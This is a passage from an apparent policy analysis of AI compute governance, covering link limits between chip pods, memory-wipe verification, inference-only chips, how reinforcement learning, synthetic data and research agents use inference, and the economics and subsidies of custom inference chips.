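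Plan A's other check is to wipe each rack's memory regularly. A pod behind a narrow link can still train by itself for weeks and build up changes to its copy of the model. A wipe destroys whatever the pod hasn't sent out, and the operator then reloads only approved weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how an inspector could confirm the wipe without trusting the machine. The inspector sends a short code, from which the machine has to calculate enough data to fill its entire memory, leaving no room for anything else. To check that the machine has stored the data, the inspector asks for random pieces of it and accepts only answers that arrive too quickly for the machine to have recalculated them.

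Amodo, an engineering company, tested parts of this on a Raspberry Pi and on a server with NVIDIA's H200 GPUs. It estimates from the results that wiping the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks take much longer to wipe. Filling a 1 TB disk took about 95 minutes, so a tray with 15 TB of disks could take over 24 hours. This widely repeated figure is projected from a single disk. Amodo hopes to shorten the time by wiping several disks in parallel or keeping them outside the racks.

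Whether daily wipes are practical depends on how long they take. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3 per cent of operators' working time, but a 24-hour wipe would leave them no time to work. At 10 MB per second, a trillion-weight update takes 28 hours to send, so a daily wipe would always interrupt it before it finished.

Astral Codex Ten expects the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, which looks optimistic given progress so far. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a tap, Amodo graded the 17 engineering projects that Plan A's approach requires and found four active, six not started and seven not on track.

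Supporters describe the deal as "trustless", meaning it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the other's declarations of how many chips it has, as well as the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. This is a fair objection to the word, although arms-control treaties have worked despite similar uncertainties. Friedman also argues that monitoring can show that a state has broken an agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in one. This objection is harder to answer with better engineering.

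### Limits on the chips themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a wider choice of restrictions. It would cover every facility with more computing power than 16 H100s. Its article on chip use would allow a new international agency to limit the links between chips and to cap their arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. If the agency couldn't verify what some chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off until it could.

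Cutting an H100's arithmetic speed to a tenth would slow training tenfold, but a single user wouldn't notice any change in how fast it generates text, because that leaves almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. However, processing an 8,000-token prompt would take almost six seconds instead of 0.6, and the chip could serve fewer people at once. A cap on memory bandwidth would slow text generation far more than it would slow training, so it would be more useful against forbidden kinds of inference.

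The chip itself could enforce such caps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares several designs. In one of them, thousands of small security circuits on the chip count down a licensed allowance of computation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. A cheaper design would adapt the counters that H100s already contain, but NVIDIA built those to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and it would take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. The paper argues that treaties only need hardware that lets inspectors see tampering, rather than prevent it, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

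Manufacturers could also build the link limit into the chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted their pods from a proposal to make chips in "fixed sets", where each chip connects quickly to a few particular chips and slowly to everything else. A built-in limit would be harder to undo than a change of cables, but it would work only for new chips.

### Compared with inference-only chips

| | Narrow links between pods | Inference-only chips |
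|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Under two years | One to four years to develop, then years to replace older chips |
| Chips already installed | Covered | Not covered |
| Undoing the restriction | Replace the networking equipment | Replace the chips |
| Inspectors | On site for as long as the limit lasts | Needed to confirm which chips a site has |
| Cost to ordinary inference | Low for text, higher where pods must share data | Depends on the design, and could be low for decode |

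The greatest advantage of narrow links is that they work on existing chips. Even if every new chip were inference-only from tomorrow, the GPUs already in data centres could still be used for training for years. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, Plan A's lead author, wants hardware engineers to develop "inference-only retrofit kits" for this reason. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company could install simple monitoring software in a few person-weeks, which would be enough for a voluntary commitment but not for a treaty between rivals.

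Narrow links would have drawbacks for inference. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. At 10 MB per second, sending the 1.3 GB cache of an 8,000-token prompt from one group to the other would take over two minutes, so these operators would have to put both groups in the same pod and give up some flexibility in how they divide the work. The largest models might need pods of several hundred chips, which could do more training than smaller pods.

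Widening a link is also much easier than replacing a chip. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly a benefit, because governments could allow large training runs again if they became safe, and because states may join a treaty more readily if they can leave it. But a new government could abandon the limits just as easily, as the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran. Networking makes up roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of an AI system, so the owner of a $10 billion cluster could restore its full training capacity for $1–2 billion, whereas the owner of $10 billion worth of inference-only chips would have to buy nearly everything again. Unless inspectors are on site, a link limit depends almost entirely on the owner choosing to comply. Inspectors could at least alert the rest of the world when an owner started rewiring.

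A government could use both measures, but their effects would not multiply. Suppose that narrow links make each training step take 100 seconds instead of ten. If the chips are also ten times slower at training, the arithmetic for each step takes 100 seconds too, but the chips can do it while the links carry the previous update, so the run is still only about ten times slower than normal. The main reason to use both is that one would still slow training if researchers found a way around the other, either by training with much less communication or by training efficiently on the restricted chips.

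## How much of frontier AI development is itself inference

Premise 3 is that progress at the frontier needs computation that inference chips cannot do. This was nearly true in 2022, when developers improved their models mainly through pre-training, the process of training a model from scratch to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Since then developers have put much more of their computing power into running models, and they use some of that inference to make better models.

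In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the think tank GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) separates two uses of this extra inference. Inference at deployment improves a single answer by letting the model think longer, while inference during training produces material for training the next model. Ord argues that the consequences for policy depend on which use grows faster. The distinction also matters for chips. Someone with a good model and enough inference chips can get all the benefits of longer thinking without training anything. A developer who wants a better model can do part of the work on inference chips but still has to change the weights elsewhere.

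### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. Software scores these attempts, called rollouts, perhaps by running the repaired program, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating rollouts is ordinary inference, and most of it is decode. Adjusting the weights needs a backward pass.

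Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so rollouts account for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every one. But they take up a much larger share of the chips' time. Near the end of a 32,000-token rollout with LLaMA 3-70B, an H100 spends so long reading the cache that it uses only about 4 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, rollouts like this take about three-quarters of the total time. Developers also discard many rollouts, because a problem that the model always or never solves gives it nothing to learn from. If they discarded half, rollouts would take about 86 per cent of the time.

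Few developers publish how they split their computing between inference and weight updates. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so in 2025 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model. It used 20 machines to generate rollouts, which is inference, and eight to update the weights. The eight still spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. Google has designed a chip, the TPU 8i, partly for generating rollouts.

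Suppose rollouts take 80 per cent of the chip time in a run on 100,000 GPUs. If the developer moves the rollouts to inference-only chips, the updates need only 20,000 GPUs and the other 80,000 are free for other work. With inference chips equivalent to 400,000 GPUs, the developer could instead use all 100,000 GPUs for updates and make the run five times as large.

Pre-training reduces this effect because inference-only chips can't do any of it. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, its 2025 model. The table shows how much of a model's development could move to inference-only chips at different ratios of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute, assuming that rollouts take 80 per cent of reinforcement learning time.

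| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Share of chip time that could move | Increase in what the same GPUs could support |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as reported for Grok 4 | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 4 times as much | 64% | 2.8 times |
| 9 times as much | 72% | 3.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning only, on an existing model | 80% | 5 times |

The chips that generate rollouts don't need fast links to one another. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from contributors' GPUs around the world. Rollout chips send back text and receive new weights after every update or every few updates, and the weights make up most of the traffic. Sending LLaMA 3-70B at 8 bits takes 1.4 seconds at 50 GB/s but nearly two hours at 10 MB/s. Low bandwidth between pods would therefore slow reinforcement learning mainly by making the rollout chips wait for the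 latest model.

Taalas's HC1 couldn't generate rollouts for a model that changes every few minutes, because the model's weights are part of the chip's wiring, unless training changed only the small adapters the chip can load. Other inference chips could be made less useful for rollouts by limiting how often they accept new weights. A chip that accepted them only once a week would suit most companies that serve customers, but a developer would have to do a week of reinforcement learning with an out-of-date model. The limit would need protection against tampering, because owners can quickly get around this kind of restriction when it depends on software, as they did with NVIDIA's mining limiter.

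### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use models to write training data. The internet has about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, according to an estimate Ord cites, but much of it is low quality. Court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because it couldn't match GPT-4 otherwise.

A reasoning model can write many proofs and programs, and software can check them and keep the best. Essays have no automatic check, so a developer could have models write many drafts, edit them and grade the results. Models can also read existing documents and discard the bad ones, and this filtering is almost entirely prefill.

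All of this could run on inference-only chips. The developer would need training hardware only for the text it kept. If it kept one document in ten, and the new model was the same size as the one writing the documents, writing would take 20 operations per weight for every six used in training, which is 77 per cent of the total arithmetic. Unlike rollouts, synthetic data can come from a model that stays the same for months, so even a hardwired chip would work if it contained a good enough model.

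Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower one. It especially helps newcomers because the stronger model can belong to someone else and run on someone else's chips. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 120 H100s one day at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Inference-only chips would make little difference to this, since the newcomer needs few chips of either kind. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies help companies stop foreign competitors from distilling their models without permission.

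A developer can also repeat the process, letting a model think for longer than usual, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and then letting the new model think for longer. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network, which started with random weights, estimated which moves were good. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to choose better moves than the network could by itself. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and then repeated the cycle.

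Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating that program 100 games to 0. It stopped improving after 40 days, 29 million games and, by Ord's calculation, about 1,160 rounds. By then the network could play at a professional level without any search.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaZero, is probably the best evidence against premise 3. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, which were inference-only, to play the games and fewer than a hundred second-generation TPUs to train the network. Over 98 per cent of the chips were therefore inference-only, and together with the training chips they were enough to take AlphaZero from random play to being the world's strongest Go program.

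Go is an unusually easy case, though, because the rules are exact, every game has a winner, and the network was tiny by today's standards. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly succeeded in doing the same with a language model. The gains might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model, which would need pre-training. Or the method might work in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but not in fields without clear answers.

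### Longer reasoning at the time of use

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of its scores on a hard mathematics test. They rose with more reinforcement learning, but also when the finished model spent more computing power on each problem. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. An earlier version of the paper, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

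effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with almost 10²⁷.

Inference-only chips could do all of the extra inference, and for someone with a small number of hard questions, it would take far less compute than training the larger model. About 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If its answers normally take 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much inference means 10 million tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, per answer. The owner could get five billion answers before using the 10²⁷ operations needed to train the larger model.

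The rule can't hold indefinitely. Performance often stops rising after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude, and Ord notes that raising that limit takes substantial research. OpenAI has made progress, and its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But there are probably many problems that a 10-billion-parameter model couldn't solve however much inference it used.

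Longer reasoning also leaves the ranking of developers much the same, because a company with a better model can let it reason for longer too. So inference chips could give many more people abilities that only the leaders had a year earlier, while the leaders stayed ahead. This is tolerable to a supporter who wants to limit the number of frontier developers. But it is a more serious failure of premise 3 if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, because a few correct answers might be enough.

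### Rules based on training compute

A government that exempts inference-only chips from controls would be assuming that the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to what it can do. The same assumption already appears in AI law. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶, together with a test of the company's revenue.

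Longer reasoning weakens these rules because it can let a model below the threshold perform like one above it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold and its American and British counterparts place no obligations on inference. It lists three other ways to stay below a threshold: fine-tuning someone else's smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model instead of training a new one. NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with reduced arithmetic speed but fast memory, raised the same problem for export controls.

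The AI Act counts inference used during training towards the threshold, but Ord argues that oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore run many rounds of improvement internally without the public or regulators knowing how capable its best model had become. Ansari cites a legal analysis that reads the Act more broadly, as also covering models used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, although regulators have yet to work out how this would apply to inference.

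Ord doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of computing power also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable models will probably still exceed them. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, for models further trained to reason at length. They could also test what models can do when given a large inference budget. Either change would make the rules more complicated.

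Regulating inference directly looks feasible in ordinary commercial settings but not against a government. Ansari examined 20 methods, including ways to monitor how customers use a model and to verify which model a provider is running. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running its own models. If a state's inference chips were exempt, it could therefore use them for rollouts or long reasoning without anyone noticing.

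### AI agents doing AI research

AI companies now use agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, to help build their next models. An agent can write code, launch an experiment and watch for errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

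By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Without anyone stepping in, the agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. It notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

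*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said agents had helped find some of the important ideas for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

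Success on separate tasks doesn't show that better models arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the pace of improvement more directly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

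According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. If so, running models had by itself raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is strong evidence that inference now contributes to frontier progress. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

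The size of the effect is much less certain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's later report on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure.

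Inference-only chips could run the agents, since writing code and reading results involve no training. But they couldn't run most of the experiments the agents design, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. A group with 100,000 inference-only chips could run a very large number of AI research agents but couldn't test most of their ideas. The agents would have to work on small models, or on problems such as tools for agents and faster inference.

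Even so, the agents' discoveries could help the group get more out of its few training chips. If training efficiency ordinarily triples each year and agents doubled the pace, it would rise ninefold each year. Better algorithms would then offset a tenfold training penalty in about one year instead of two. If one laboratory published its discoveries, everyone else could benefit too.

To deal with dangerous acceleration, IFP proposes that the government encourage companies to move computing power from the most dangerous work to safety research and serving customers if automated research crosses a risk threshold. Inference-only chips would make it harder to move that capacity back into pre-training. But they can run an agent working on the next frontier model just as easily as a customer's chatbot, so someone would have to check how the chips were used.

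### How laboratories divide their computing power

The effect of inference-only chips on a laboratory depends on how it uses its GPUs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. A laboratory with that budget could have moved the 29 per cent spent on serving users to inference chips, plus whatever part of its research consisted of rollouts, synthetic data generation and testing.

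Agents were probably still a fairly small part of OpenAI's research computing in October 2026. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 of inference a day, 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million at list prices. That is about an eighth of OpenAI's 2024 research budget, and its spending has grown a great deal since then. The real total could be several times higher, because the heaviest users spend far more than the median. If usage doubled every month for three more months, the total would be eight times as large, so the current division of computing power may soon change.

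OpenAI has also shown that a laboratory can reassign many of its GPUs within a week. On 7 August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the GPU capacity used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the capacity used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the combined capacity. They also suggest that if inference-only chips took over rollouts, laboratories would soon put the freed GPUs to other uses.

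### What a newcomer would still need

Supporters of inference-only chips can reply that someone still has to pre-train the model and update its weights. Reinforcement learning makes good attempts more likely, so it needs a model that already produces some. A language model with random weights almost never will. Ord also describes reinforcement learning as extremely inefficient for frontier models, because a 10,000-token rollout may end in a single mark of right or wrong, while pre-training provides a correct answer at every token. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations on Grok 4's post-training, apparently without a large improvement in performance.

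About 29,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would take 100 days to do 10²⁶ operations. If Grok 4's pre-training and reinforcement learning each took that many operations, a newcomer trying to match it from scratch would need 29,000 H100s for 100 days of pre-training, however many inference chips it had. If rollouts took 80 per cent of the chip time in reinforcement learning and ran on the inference chips, the newcomer would need only about 5,800 H100s for the updates over another 100 days. Pre-training would therefore determine how large a training cluster it had to acquire.

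The reply is weaker where newcomers can use open-weight models, whose weights are publicly downloadable. A newcomer who started with one could skip pre-training and might need only the 5,800 GPUs, which many companies and most large states could obtain. But the newcomer would depend on the open model's quality, and would fall behind if the leaders pre-trained much better models and stopped publishing comparable weights. Training methods that use only forward passes could further reduce the need for GPUs, but how much compute they would require at this scale is unknown.

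Premise 3 is therefore strongest for developers who must pre-train their own models and weakest for those who can improve someone else's. Scarce training hardware can still hold back a newcomer, but each GPU becomes more valuable, to newcomers and leaders alike, when inference chips can do the rollouts. If a leader has 100,000 GPUs, a newcomer has 5,000, and both can buy all the inference chips they want, the leader still has 20 times as much capacity for updating weights. But the newcomer can do reinforcement learning on a scale that would previously have taken 25,000 GPUs.

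## The economics of custom chips and the effect on training capacity

Inference-only chips can take over rollouts and the work of serving users only if companies make enough of them, and a company will design such a chip only if it expects to earn back the cost. Premise 4, that steering money to these chips does not add to the world's training capacity, therefore depends on whether the money changes what companies build. It also depends on what happens to the GPUs that the new chips replace.

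### Fixed costs and break-even

A chip company spends heavily before it can sell any chips. Engineers design the circuits, test them in simulation, and write a compiler and other software. The factory also needs a set of masks, the stencils through which lithography machines print the circuits.

Estimates of the total cost of designing a chip vary widely. International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, puts it at $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, one of the most advanced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for about $314 million of that and verification for $154 million. A set of masks costs much less, at over $20 million on a 3-nanometre process, according to *Generative AI and custom silicon*, a page from HCLTech, which sells engineering services.

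In 2018 IBS put the cost of a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering doubts IBS's numbers, because only two or three such chips would exist if that figure were right, and because designers reuse a lot of existing software. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates only $35 million for a language-model chip on an older 7-nanometre process, including masks, design tools and labour.

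The first version of a chip often has faults. Synopsys (2025), which sells chip-design software, reports that at least 58 per cent of custom chips needed a redesign in 2024. Each revision takes a few months, and by 2022 Intel had gone through 12 versions of one server processor without finishing its tests, according to SemiAnalysis. AI chip companies now release a new generation every 12 months instead of every 18 to 24, so a six-month delay can use up half a chip's time as the latest model.

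A company recovers its fixed cost once it has made enough chips:

break-even volume = fixed cost / saving per chip

A cloud company that uses its own chips saves the difference between the cost of doing the work on them and the cost of doing it on GPUs. For a start-up, the equivalent is the profit on each chip sold. If the fixed cost is $300 million and each chip saves $6,000, break-even is 50,000 chips. A 40 per cent chance that model designs change before the chip has saved anything would lower the expected saving to $3,600 per chip and raise break-even to about 83,000 chips.

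These costs are small for the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Spread over that many chips, $300 million comes to about $214 each. *Chiplet Cloud* used an estimate that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year, and calculated that a custom chip would justify its fixed cost if it improved the cost per token by a factor of 1.14.

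Custom chips are much harder for smaller companies to justify. Live in the Future's *Only 7 Companies Can Afford Custom AI Chips* gives 16,700 chips as the minimum needed to recover a $500 million design cost. That minimum is correct only if each chip saves about $30,000, which is roughly the whole price of a GPU. If each chip saved half as much, the minimum would double.

A chip with a model built into it has to break even while people still want that model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for such chips, estimates that one holding a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $415 in a run of 10,000 and $190 in a run of 100,000. These figures assume an old 28-nanometre process and a fixed cost of $2.5 million, which covers little more than the masks. If design and software added $30 million, each chip in the run of 10,000 would cost $3,000 more. Taalas can spread much of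 that cost across models because it changes only the last layers of wiring from one model to the next.

Software, the largest item in IBS's estimate, may become cheaper. *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready* (Dina, 2026) reports that a start-up called Infinity is building an AI agent meant to get any AI chip running models within days. If these tools halved the software bill, IBS's total would fall from $725 million to $568 million. Such tools would also make it easier to write training software for a chip sold without any.

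### Why buyers pay for flexibility

AI companies have to order chips years ahead without knowing how many customers they will have. Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, some of them running to 2045, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. If they left, Anthropic could use its GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips for training or research. Inference-only chips would stand idle unless Anthropic had rollouts or other inference to run on them.

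Demand can also jump. In March 2025, when a new image generator brought OpenAI a million users in an hour, the company borrowed computing power from its research division, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. It could do this because the same GPUs were good at both research and serving users.

Changes in model design are another source of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that long design cycles and high fixed costs make custom chips risky when models change quickly. The owner of a GPU can adapt to a new kind of model by writing new software. GPUs are also often reused as they age. A laboratory can train on its newest GPUs, move them to serving users when faster ones arrive, and eventually sell them to a buyer with more modest needs. An inference-only chip can't be used for training and would probably resell for less.

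A large operator doesn't need every chip to be flexible. If a laboratory always uses at least 20 of its 100 units of capacity to serve users, it can run that steady load on inference-only chips and meet the peaks with GPUs. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A company with software like that could add another kind of chip fairly easily. A hospital with a single rack can't split its workload this way, though it may also have no interest in training models.

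### The price of being unable to train

Suppose two $20,000 chips are equally good at inference but only one can train models. A buyer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance they will no longer need the chip after two years. By then the flexible chip would resell for $8,000 and the inference-only chip for $4,000, because fewer people would want it. The expected loss from choosing the inference-only chip is 30 per cent of the $4,000 difference, or $1,200, so the maker has to charge $1,200 less for it.

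Subtracting this $1,200 from the expected saving of $3,600 per chip leaves $2,400, which raises the break-even point from 83,000 chips to 125,000. The resale prices are invented, but they show how a 6 per cent discount could decide whether a company goes ahead with a chip. A government could pay the $1,200 per chip, which would cost about $100 million for 83,000 chips.

The lost sales would be greater for chips that customers do train on, such as the TPU 8i and Trainium. Google or Amazon would have to turn away some customers or make a separate version, which would have its own fixed costs. It would be cheaper to make one design and permanently disable some circuits on some of the chips, as chip companies already do to sell cut-price versions of a processor. But training and inference use mostly the same circuits, so the manufacturer may not be able to disable much without impairing inference.

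The small memory of a decode chip like Groq's already discourages people from training on it, so the loss from making it inference-only would be close to zero. A flat subsidy for inference-only chips would therefore attract makers of chips that were already bad at training. The government would get more for its money by basing the subsidy on how much worse a chip had become at training.

### Deals, funding and failures

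In the largest deal so far, NVIDIA, which makes training chips, took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of the inference-chip company Groq in December 2025. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to NVIDIA, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). The reported price was $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's earlier valuation of about $7 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reports that NVIDIA is putting Groq's design into its own products. US Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to NVIDIA with concerns about competition. The deal shows a risk for the safety strategy, since money invested in an independent inference-chip company may end up strengthening a GPU supplier.

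The big AI companies are also designing more of their own chips. HCLTech reports that Meta announced four generations of inference chips in March 2026, due six months apart, and that OpenAI was finishing a chip with Broadcom, which develops custom chips for large customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic has a team of 15 working on chips. However, much of the money goes to flexible accelerators. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed at least $121 billion to hosting by Google and has a separate agreement to lease Google's chips through Broadcom.

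Start-ups have had little trouble raising money. SambaNova, an American company, raised $1 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion (Deutscher, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, 2026). A South Korean company raised $620 million and is now worth $2.9 billion, almost four times its previous valuation (Rojas, *A Seoul chip startup closed a $620 million round this fall*, 2026). Moffett AI, a Chinese company, raised nearly RMB 1 billion, or roughly $140 million (TechNode, *AI inference chipmaker Moffett AI raises nearly RMB 1 billion*, 2026).

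Fractile, a London start-up, raised $720 million in November at a $7 billion valuation, up from about $1 billion in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). It has no product yet and plans its first chip for 2027. Its founder, Walter Goodwin, expects stacking custom memory and processing circuits together to make inference up to ten times as fast. Anthropic has reportedly shown interest in becoming an early customer.

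These four companies together raised nearly $2.5 billion in about five months. They compete on speed and running costs. The South Korean company, for instance, advertises twice as many users per kilowatt as a leading rival. Making their chips unable to train models would not help these companies win customers.

Other chip start-ups have failed. Graphcore, a British company once worth $2.8 billion, sold itself to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than its investors had put in. Untether AI, a Canadian maker of inference chips, closed in June 2025 when AMD hired its engineers, and stopped supporting the chips it had sold. Such failures give cautious buyers another reason to stay with NVIDIA.

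### Whether public money would change what companies build

With so much private money available, a grant to an inference-chip company may pay for work that would have happened anyway. The British government's Sovereign AI fund and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile's November round alongside Founders Fund, BlackRock, Alphabet's CapitalG and many others. Investors who had just raised the company's valuation sevenfold could probably have supplied the public share as well. If there were a 90 per cent chance that private investors would have replaced a public investment of $100 million, the public money would on average pay for $10 million of extra development.

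Axelera, a Dutch company whose chips run AI in equipment outside data centres, is seeking European Union grants while it negotiates to raise $400 million, according to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). Governments may have good reasons to support such companies, such as depending less on American suppliers, but those reasons have little to do with the chips being poorly suited to training AI models.

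Public money is more likely to make a difference if it pays for things customers don't ask for. No private investor has a reason to make a chip worse at training, or to pay engineers for months of trying to train models on it. A public fund could require both as a condition of investing, but it would have to do so early. A company that plans to sell its first chip next year has already settled most of the design, so the condition would probably apply only to its second chip.

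Philanthropists could afford to build a prototype on an old process. A set of 28-nanometre masks costs $2–3 million, though the design work would cost more. The chip would be slow, but it could show whether hardware can block the backward pass's matrix multiplications without harming inference, which is not yet known. Finding out would not require spending more than SambaNova's investors.

### Where the freed GPUs go

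Even if a subsidy leads to more inference-only chips, it could increase training. Suppose a laboratory has 100 flexible units of capacity and uses 60 to serve users and 40 to train. It then adds inference-only chips that can do the work of 30 units. These chips handle half of the serving, which frees 30 flexible units, and training capacity rises from 40 to 70. If the new chips instead replace 30 flexible units, the laboratory has 70 flexible units left. It still needs 30 for serving, so training capacity stays at 40.

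In general, if each inference-only unit displaces d flexible units,

training capacity = 40 + 30 × (1 − d)

| Flexible units displaced by each new unit | Flexible units left | Still serving users | Available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 55 | 30 | 25 |

The table assumes users' demand stays the same. If cheaper inference led them to use 90 units instead of 60, the laboratory would still need 60 flexible units to serve them, and training capacity would stay at 40 even with no displacement.

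Real laboratories may have less to gain than this one, because they already use most of their computing for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers. If its chips were divided the same way as its spending, moving all the work of serving customers to inference-only chips would increase its research capacity by at most half, though moving rollouts as well would free more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold each year, a rate at which it grows by half in three and a half months.

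Freed GPUs also do not always go back to the AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates in its documentation that this used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. It notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research because the cloud company controls it. If inference-only chips replaced those GPUs, the cloud company would decide how to reuse the GPUs and might rent them to a different developer.

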